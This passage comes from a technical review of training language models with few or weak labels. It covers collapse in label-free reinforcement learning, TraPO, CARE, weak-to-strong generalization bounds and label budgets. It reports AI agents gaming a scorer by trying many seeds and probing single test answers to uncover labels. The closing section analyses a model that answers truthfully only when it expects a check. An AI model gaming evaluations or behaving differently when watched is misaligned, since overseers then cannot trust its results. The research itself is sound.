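The behavior of single problems doesn't explain why collapse depends on how many there are. He and colleagues found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem. Ding explains this with a model of N problems that each have two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem i are

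zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

The number uᵢ changes only when its own problem comes up in training. The number v stands for anything that moves all answers the same way, such as a general preference for +, so training on any problem changes it. The constant λ is the strength of this shared influence.

Suppose half the problems lean toward + and half toward −, all equally strongly, so their effects on v cancel. If chance then raises v slightly, confidence rises on the problems leaning toward + and falls on the others. While the preferred answers have probabilities below 79%, F increases with confidence, so the + problems now raise v more than the − problems lower it, and v rises further. Above 79%, F decreases as confidence grows, and the imbalance fades.

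Whether the imbalance gets large enough to change any answers depends on how long the problems remain uncertain. With more problems, each comes up less often and takes longer to become certain, while v changes at every step. Comparing the two speeds shows that the imbalance grows by a total factor of

(F* / F₀)^(λ²N),

where F₀ is the value of F at the start and F* is its maximum, about 0.096. If λ is 0.1 and the model starts with a 62% preference on each problem, this is about 1.67^(N/100). The imbalance grows 1.7-fold with 100 problems, 13-fold with 500 and 170-fold with 1,000.

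In Ding's simulations, collapse became more likely than not once the factor reached about 13 or 14. This gives a critical number of problems

N_c ≈ 2.6 / (λ² ln(F* / F₀)),

or a little over 500 in the example. The simulations put it at 536. With fewer problems, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. With more, every problem ended up with the same answer and accuracy fell to 50%, while the reward rose to its maximum. That 500 is close to the threshold in the experiments by He and colleagues is not evidence for the theory, because nobody has measured λ in a language model.

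Better evidence comes from a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, which Ding trained to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. One version was built so that no change could push all its answers the same way, and it never collapsed. When Ding put a shared influence back in, the network collapsed, and more often as the influence got stronger. But measurements on the initial networks underestimated the risk of collapse. One network should have been safe because almost all its answers were already confident, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

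Ding also tried rewarding the network for giving + and − equally often. This stopped it from giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned a balanced rule unrelated to the sums.

### Mixing labeled and unlabeled problems

Correct answers to some of the problems provide a reward that doesn't depend on the model's own estimate of the answer. In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much a few thousand correct answers help when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of math problems.

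| Training problems | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | original model | 19.0% |
| 45,000 unlabeled | best label-free method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labeled | correct answers only | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labeled, 3,000 unlabeled | majority vote on the unlabeled | 39.2% |
| 1,000 labeled, 3,000 unlabeled | entropy-based reward on the unlabeled | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labeled, 3,000 unlabeled | TraPO | 42.6% |
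| 4,000 labeled | correct answers only | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labeled, 12,000 unlabeled | TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 labeled | correct answers only | 45.5% |

Simply adding the unlabeled problems hardly helped. Compared with training on the 1,000 labels alone, an entropy-based reward, which favors low uncertainty, gained 0.6 points, and majority voting lost 0.2. The labels did not stop the model from learning wrong answers to the unlabeled problems.

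TraPO uses the labeled problems to choose which unlabeled problems to train on. It first trains on the labeled problems alone and records how often the model solves each one as training proceeds. For each unlabeled problem, it records how often the model gives the majority answer. It then trains on the unlabeled problems whose records are closest in shape to the average record for labeled problems.

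Suppose the average success rate on labeled problems goes from 20% to 40% to 60%. An unlabeled problem that goes from 10% to 20% to 30% rises in the same proportions, so its similarity is 1. One that stays at 90% gets 0.93, and one that falls from 60% to 40% to 20% gets 0.71. In practice, accuracy on the most similar tenth of unlabeled problems was over 40 percentage points higher than on the least similar tenth. However, a wrong majority answer that steadily gains support would also produce rising rates, so the method could still accept errors that the model learns in the same way as correct answers.

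With 4,000 labels, TraPO matched training on 45,000. It did slightly worse on two benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC, although Yang and colleagues write that it did better on every one. It also remained stable with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which collapsed within tens of steps when trained without labels.

### Choosing which problems to label

Yang and colleagues used a fixed set of labeled problems. Wang and colleagues instead used a procedure that selected which problems would receive correct answers during training. It could select up to 20% of the roughly 17,000 training problems, or about 3,400 per pass through the data. The remaining problems normally used the majority answer.

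Choosing the 20% at random did not prevent collapse, and average accuracy was about the same as with no labels. Choosing the problems on which the model's answers were most divided also failed.

A better criterion is how much a correct label would change the training signal. Suppose five of eight solutions give the same wrong answer and the other three are correct. The majority vote rewards the five and penalizes the three, and the correct label reverses this. If the other three are also wrong, no solution should be rewarded, so the correct label only cancels the bad signal. By Wang and colleagues' measure, the change is 5.7 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. A label helps most when the model sometimes finds the right answer but usually gives the same wrong one.

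Calculating this requires the correct answers, so in practice the method, called CARE, estimates it using two small classifiers trained on the labels collected so far. One estimates whether a majority answer is right, and the other estimates how much a correction would change the signal. CARE keeps the majority answer for the problems where it seems most reliable, requests labels for the most valuable of the remaining problems, and discards the rest.

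| Model | No labels | 20%, random | 20%, largest true change | 20%, CARE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2% | 22.9% | 22.8% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0% | 32.2% | 35.0% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 35.5% | 39.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

CARE did better than choosing labels by their true value, even though it can only estimate that value. This is probably mainly because it discards doubtful problems, whereas the other methods train on the majority answer for every problem they don't label. All of those methods improved when Wang and colleagues trained on the labeled 20% of problems alone. When labels are limited, discarding bad majority answers may therefore help as much as choosing labels well. With labels for 40% of the problems, CARE matched full labeling on the smallest model.

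### Why training uses so many labels

Choosing a probe's sign takes one bit, and 17 labels could pick one preference out of 1,000, yet these experiments used thousands of labels. Several differences between the theory and the experiments probably explain this, but that is an interpretation, because no experiment described here varied them separately.

Knowing the answer to one math problem usually doesn't help determine the answer to another. A set of 17,000 unrelated problems therefore has 17,000 components, and logic alone would require a label for each. Training needs fewer labels because the same model learns from all the problems, so learning to solve one can help it solve others. This connection between problems is much weaker than a logical rule such as "exactly one of these two is true".

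The evidence used in place of constraints is also unreliable. The votes behind a majority answer all come from the same model, so they share its biases. Accuracy differed greatly between the unlabeled problems that TraPO ranked highest and lowest, which suggests that labels are a good guide to only some problems.

Counting arguments also assume that the candidate labelings stay the same while the trainer collects anchors. During reinforcement learning, the model's answers keep changing, so a majority that was right at the start can be wrong later. Labels have to keep counteracting this drift, and a small share of them may not be enough. In Ding's equations, replacing the majority answer with the correct one on a random 20% of problems slows the initial growth of a shared imbalance by only about a third if the model starts with a 62% preference for the right answer on those problems. Ding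 did not test this case, but it fits the finding that 20% random labels failed to prevent collapse.

An anchor in the counting arguments only rules out rival labelings, while a labeled problem in reinforcement learning also gives the model practice. The 1,000 labeled problems that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 19.0% to 39.4% did both, so 1,000 is not an estimate of how many labels are needed to select the right answers from what the model already knows. The label-free methods reached 38.3% on a larger set of problems, which suggests that much of the improvement did not require labels to select the answers.

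## Anchors from supervisors weaker than the model

When a model is more capable than the people or models that label its training data, many of the labels will be wrong. OpenAI researchers studied this in 2023 by having small language models (the *supervisors*) label data for much larger ones (the *students*). If a student becomes more accurate than its supervisor, researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalization*.

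### Training GPT-4 on a small model's labels

For each task, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained three models. They made the supervisor by training a small pretrained model on correct labels. They then trained a large model on the supervisor's answers to new examples, and another copy of the large model on correct labels. The accuracy of that copy serves as a ceiling for what the student could achieve, and the measure of success is

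gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as judging ethical questions and detecting sentiment, students with very weak supervisors recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% when the two models were close in size. When predicting which chatbot response people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

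The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping at the best moment raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

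To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains, this term compares the student's probability with the same probability rounded to 0 or 1. The full loss is

L = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor) + α × CE(student, rounded student),

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a prediction fits a label. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 20% probability of being true, the student gives it 90%, and α is 1/2. Without the extra term, training pulls the student toward 20%. With it, the target is the average of 20% and 100%, or 60%, so the student can keep its answer. The term also protects a student that is confidently wrong. Like the confidence reward R for the bridge, it strengthens whatever the model already favors.

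With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt smaller students. Later tests found smaller benefits. In a follow-up by the research group EleutherAI, the term was the only one of several methods to show possible signs of consistent improvement. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement with GPT-2 models.

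### Methods found by AI agents

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had recovered almost the entire gap on one dataset. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The task was again to predict which chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

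One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, starts with contrast-consistent search on the student's activations. It sets each probe's sign by a majority vote of the weak labels, which only need to be somewhat better than chance for this step. It then trains the student mainly on examples where the probe and the supervisor agree.

The 97% is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about, so they were no longer relying only on the weak supervisor.

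The methods also transferred unevenly. The best one worked on datasets of math and code solutions. Another, which relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, worked on math but failed on code. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which is within the noise.

### Wrong labels with correctly labeled neighbors

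A supervisor that is itself a model makes errors that depend on the example, so a capable student could learn to copy them. Random errors would be harder to copy, because nothing about an example would indicate that its label was wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes a condition under which the student still corrects the supervisor's example-dependent errors. The wrongly labeled examples must have enough correctly labeled *neighbors*, which are similar examples, such as paraphrases, to which the student tends to give the same label.

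Suppose there are 100 true statements, in ten groups of ten paraphrases each. The supervisor wrongly marks ten of the statements false, so it is 90% accurate. The student always gives paraphrases the same label.

- If each group contains one of the errors, the student can match either nine labels in a group or one. The best fit marks every statement true. The student then disagrees with 10% of its labels and makes no mistakes.
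- If all ten errors are in the same group, the student can match every label, and it copies all ten errors.

Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound for examples that share the same true label. Let α be the share that the supervisor gets wrong, and D the share on which the student disagrees with the supervisor. For a student that always gives neighbors the same label, and as long as D is not too large,

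student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2).

The number c measures how well the correctly labeled examples connect to the wrongly labeled ones. For any sufficiently large set of correctly labeled examples that the student could get right, more than a share cp of the wrongly labeled examples must have a neighbor in the set, where p is the set's share of all correctly labeled examples. With one error per group, c can be as close to 1 as we like, and the bound is close to 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 5%. With all the errors in one group, c and D are both 0, so the bound is 10%, which equals the student's actual error. A more general version of the bound adds a penalty for students that sometimes label neighbors differently.

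Lang and colleagues tested this on movie reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", labeled it negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and left it unlabeled if the two words appeared equally often. The student was a linear classifier that took a language model's numerical summary of each review as input.

| True sentiment | Rule's error | Measured c | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
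|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, as the bounds had suggested. It also learned to classify reviews that contained neither "incredible" nor "horrible", with error rates of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones. A student that only counted words could have matched the rule exactly by looking for those two words, and would have learned nothing about other reviews. Whether a student improves on its labels therefore depends on which examples it treats as similar.

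Neighboring examples can't be used to correct a wrong label if they are mislabeled in the same way. A supervisor that believes a common misconception will probably mislabel every paraphrase of it, and a supervisor with coherent false beliefs will also mislabel the statements that follow from the misconception.

Some methods use similar examples to decide which weak labels to train on. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) does this for steps of reasoning about biology. It has several automated supervisors judge each step, and rates a label as most reliable if the supervisors agree both on that step and on the 20 most similar ones. Because this rating measures agreement, a mistake that all the supervisors make throughout a group of similar steps would get the highest rating.

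### Errors that the student cannot express

Another explanation is that a student drops errors that it has no way to express. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference. They call the student's error on the supervisor's labels the *misfit*, and show that

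student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

For example, if true is 1 and false is 0, a supervisor that mislabels one of ten paraphrases of a true statement has an error of 0.1. A student that must give all ten the same number fits the labels best with 0.9. Its misfit is (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²)/10 = 0.09, and its error is 0.1² = 0.01, which is exactly the supervisor's error minus the misfit. If all ten labels are wrong, the student gives every paraphrase a 0, so its misfit is 0 and its error is 1, the same as the supervisor's.

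The proof is geometric. Of all the sets of answers the student can give, training finds the one closest to the supervisor's labels. Suppose these sets include the truth and are *convex*, meaning that the student can also give any average of two of them. The student could then move in a straight line from its answers toward the truth, but this can't bring it closer to the supervisor's labels, since it is already as close as possible. The angle at the student's position between the supervisor and the truth is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

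The convexity assumption holds when training changes only a model's last layer, but usually not when it changes the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted average of several models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

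On this account, the student keeps every supervisor error it can express. A supervisor with a large error could therefore be a better teacher than a more accurate one if the student can't express that error but copies all of the more accurate supervisor's mistakes.

A trainer can measure misfit without any correct labels and could use it to choose a supervisor, but misfit shows an improvement only if the student can express the truth. Otherwise, some of the misfit may come from correct labels that the student failed to learn. With a perfect supervisor, for example, such a student would have a positive misfit and still do worse than the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues allow for this by adding an error term that grows with the distance between the truth and the closest answers the student can give.

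### Two worlds with the same unlabeled data

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, showed that even unlimited unlabeled data can leave a trainer unable to tell whether a student improves on its supervisor. Their example has three features, u, z and v, which are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Two supervisors give each example the labels

g₁ = 2u + z + v and g₂ = −2u + z − v.

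The student can use u and z but not v. It learns 2u + z from supervisor 1's labels and −2u + z from supervisor 2's. The correct answer is u/2 + v in world A and −u/2 − v in world B. The features, the supervisors' labels and the resulting students are the same in both worlds, so a trainer without correct labels can't tell which world they are in. The table gives the average squared errors.

| | World A | World B |
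|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student of the best mix | 2 | 2 |

The student of supervisor 1 ignores v. This makes it less accurate than its supervisor by 1 in world A, where the supervisor is right about v, and more accurate by 3 in world B, where the supervisor has the sign of v wrong.

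The best weights for the supervisors also differ between the two worlds. If labels from supervisor 1 get weight w and those from supervisor 2 get 1 − w, the student learns (4w − 2)u + z. In world A, the coefficient of u should be 1/2, so the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8. In world B, it should be −1/2, so the best weights are 3/8 and 5/8. A trainer who uses the weights for the wrong world gets an error of 3 instead of 2. Equal weights give 2.25 in both worlds, and Li and Cai prove that every method without anchors has an average error of at least 2.25 in one of the two worlds.

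### What clean anchors must estimate

A trainer can resolve this with *clean* anchors, which are labels from a source without systematic errors. To see what they need to measure, let f be the correct answer and s the student's answer. The student's average squared error is

average of s² − 2 × average of sf + average of f².

When we compare two students, the last term cancels. The first term depends only on the students' answers, so we can calculate it from unlabeled data. That leaves the average of f times the difference between their answers. In the example, this difference is a multiple of u, so the trainer needs only the average of fu, which is 1/2 in world A and −1/2 in world B.

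Each random anchor gives one value of fu, with a variance of 1. If the trainer sets the weights using the average over n anchors, the student's error exceeds the minimum by 1/n on average. With 25 anchors, the expected error is 2.04, compared with 2.25 for equal weights.

To find out whether the student beats its supervisor, a trainer needs a different number, the average of fv, because the student leaves out v. The trainer could therefore know the best weights and still not know whether using the supervisors' labels directly would be better.

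More supervisors create more differences between students to measure. Ten supervisors give at most nine independent differences, or directions, however many features the student uses. Li and Cai prove that choosing weights with n anchors gives an expected excess error roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of unresolved directions.

A direction may need no anchors if the trainer knows exactly how the supervisors learned. For example, if each supervisor fitted the correct answers by least squares using known features, the trainer can recover the part of the truth that those features capture from the supervisor's labels. Anchors are then needed only for the part that every supervisor misses. If this resolves six of the nine directions, d falls to 3, and the trainer needs a third as many anchors for the same expected error. A direction that lies only partly in the missed part adds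 a fraction to d. In simulations with a fixed number of anchors, the excess error roughly doubled when d rose from 2 to 4, and again when it rose from 4 to 8.

Suppose there are at least three supervisors, and each one's labels are a multiple of the truth plus an error that is uncorrelated with what students learn from the other supervisors. As with label models, the trainer can then use the relations among the supervisors to work out everything needed to choose the weights except one number, a common scale. The scale stays unknown because doubling the truth and halving every supervisor's multiple would leave the labels unchanged. Anchors can be used to estimate it equally well with three supervisors or three hundred. The trainer would still have to use anchors to measure separately whether the student beats its supervisors.

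Checking many such comparisons can take more anchors, depending on how similar the comparisons are. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 anchors were enough to tell whether students beat their supervisors, even across 256 comparisons, when all the comparisons depended on the same unknown. When the unknowns were independent, the number of anchors needed rose from 175 for two comparisons to 749 for 256.

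These results assume squared error and a linear student, such as one that trains only its last layer. All the experiments used synthetic data. In one simulation, the supervisors' accuracy correlated only weakly with how much a student learned from them (a rank correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the supervisors' errors had no particular structure). Li and Cai leave open whether the same happens with real supervisors.

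### Learning which weak labels to believe

A trainer can also try to discard the wrong labels before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small neural network that uses the supervisor's activations at the end of each answer to estimate how likely that answer is to be right. They then train the student only on the answers with the highest estimates.

The network needs questions with known answers to learn what the supervisor's activations look like when the supervisor is right. These questions don't have to come from the task the student will train on. For multiple-choice questions, the network was trained on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and applied to five other datasets. For math, it was trained on one set of problems and applied to a harder set. For chess puzzles, both sets came from the same collection. The network was less reliable when the task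 format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

The table shows students' accuracy after training on equal numbers of labels.

| Task | Supervisor and student | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Selected weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Multiple choice | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
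| Math | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Selecting which weak labels to use helped most clearly for OLMo2 on multiple-choice questions, where selected labels added seven percentage points and randomly chosen ones added less than one. For Qwen3 on the same task, randomly chosen weak labels worked nearly as well as correct labels, so selection could add little.

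In chess, the larger Qwen3 student did better with selected weak labels than with ordinary correct labels. Most of the gain came from the choice of puzzles, which tended to be easier. Training on the same puzzles with the official solutions instead of the supervisor's moves gave 43.6% accuracy, almost as high as with the weak labels. The supervisor's moves may also have helped slightly, because a chess program rates some moves that the dataset counts as wrong above the official solution.

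A trainer may need some correct labels from the student's own task to decide how many weak labels to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to find a cutoff above which the share of wrong labels is probably below a chosen limit. For example, if 4% of the checked labels above a cutoff are wrong, the trainer must have checked about 420 of them to be 95% confident that the true share is below 10%. In their test with a 10% limit, the cutoff kept 16% of the weak labels.

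A trust function may fail on a false belief that the supervisor represents the same way as a true one. The probes Slocum and colleagues trained had this problem with the most plausible implanted facts. Correct labels on other topics may not help the trust function tell such a false belief from a true one.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

If correct labels are available but expensive, a trainer has to decide how to divide the budget between correct and weak labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this with a small supervisor, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and a larger student, Llama-3 8B. They assumed that a weak label costs a tenth as much as a correct one. The student trained on weak labels first, then correct ones. The table gives the best results for prompts that included two example questions with weak labels, averaged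 over three datasets.

| Budget, in correct labels | Accuracy | Share of labels that are weak |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 63% | 100% |
| 65 | 75% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 84% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 88% | 0% |

With a small budget, it was best to buy only weak labels, because a few dozen correct ones were not enough to train the student. A mixture was best with a medium budget, and only correct labels with a large one. At a budget of 257, nine in ten labels in the best mixture were weak, so about half the money went to each kind. Choosing which examples to label correctly also helped a little at that budget. Accuracy was 79% when Mallen and Belrose chose examples on which the student was least certain after its weak training, up from 77% with random examples and prompts without example questions.

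The budgets don't include the 8,000 correct labels used to train the supervisor. The results are therefore more relevant to a trainer who already has such a supervisor than to one who would have to create it.

Larger students needed fewer labels. On MMLU questions, even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. This suggests that a few labels can be enough when a capable model needs them only to identify the task.

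*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) also found that a few good labels could be more useful for producing many weaker ones than for training on directly. The experiment, on people's preferences between chatbot responses, trained a probe on 500 human labels and used it to label the rest of the dataset. Training on human labels alone became better somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels. The exact number probably depends on the training method, since the one used here was unusually sensitive to wrong labels.

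Another option is to pay for an expert only when a model is likely to be wrong. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a procedure that does this while keeping the overall error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. In a test on classifying articles, GPT-4o replaced about 14% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 8%. Choosing between the two models for each article raised the share replaced to about 42%, because they were reliable on different articles.

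### Models that are truthful only when they expect a check

A capable model might learn to answer truthfully only where it expects someone to check, and its other answers could be anything. Together, these answers form a rival to the true labeling, and the problem is the same as when a trainer takes anchors only from questions that the supervisor gets right. If the model can recognize every statement that has an anchor, no number of anchors will rule out the rival labeling.

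Burns and colleagues raise a similar concern, that a student might learn to predict what its supervisor would say. They note that this may be less of a problem in their experiments than it will be with future models. Their students probably had not already learned to represent a small model's mistakes, whereas future models are likely to represent human judgments in detail. Their students had also seen many good human answers in pretraining, which may have made the correct answers easier to bring out.

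Anchors can provide evidence about unchecked statements if the model can't predict which statements will be checked. Suppose a trainer picks 300 statements at random, investigates them after the model has answered, and finds no errors. If nothing distinguished these statements from the rest, the trainer can be 95% confident that the model is wrong on fewer than 1% of all such statements. The result provides no evidence about the others if the model could tell which ones the trainer would investigate.

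Even occasional mistakes about which statements are checkable can expose a model. Suppose it mistakes 2% of the checked statements for unchecked ones and answers half of those falsely. Then it will answer 1% of anchors falsely, and 300 anchors have a 95% chance of including at least one false answer. The trainer would still have to rule out ordinary error, for instance by comparing equally difficult questions that differ in how likely they seem to be checked.

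Useful anchors for this purpose include questions whose answers become known only later, and questions that look impossible to check but that the trainer has investigated at great expense. Some statements may be impossible to investigate. Li and Cai's analysis has a similar limit. If no anchors fall in some region of the data, adding anchors elsewhere doesn't reduce the worst-case error from missing that region.

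Training on the false answers that such checks reveal could make the model better at recognizing checks instead of more truthful, and either change would improve its score on the same anchors. To tell which happened, a trainer has to test the model on anchors that were kept out of training and that the model still can't recognize as checks.
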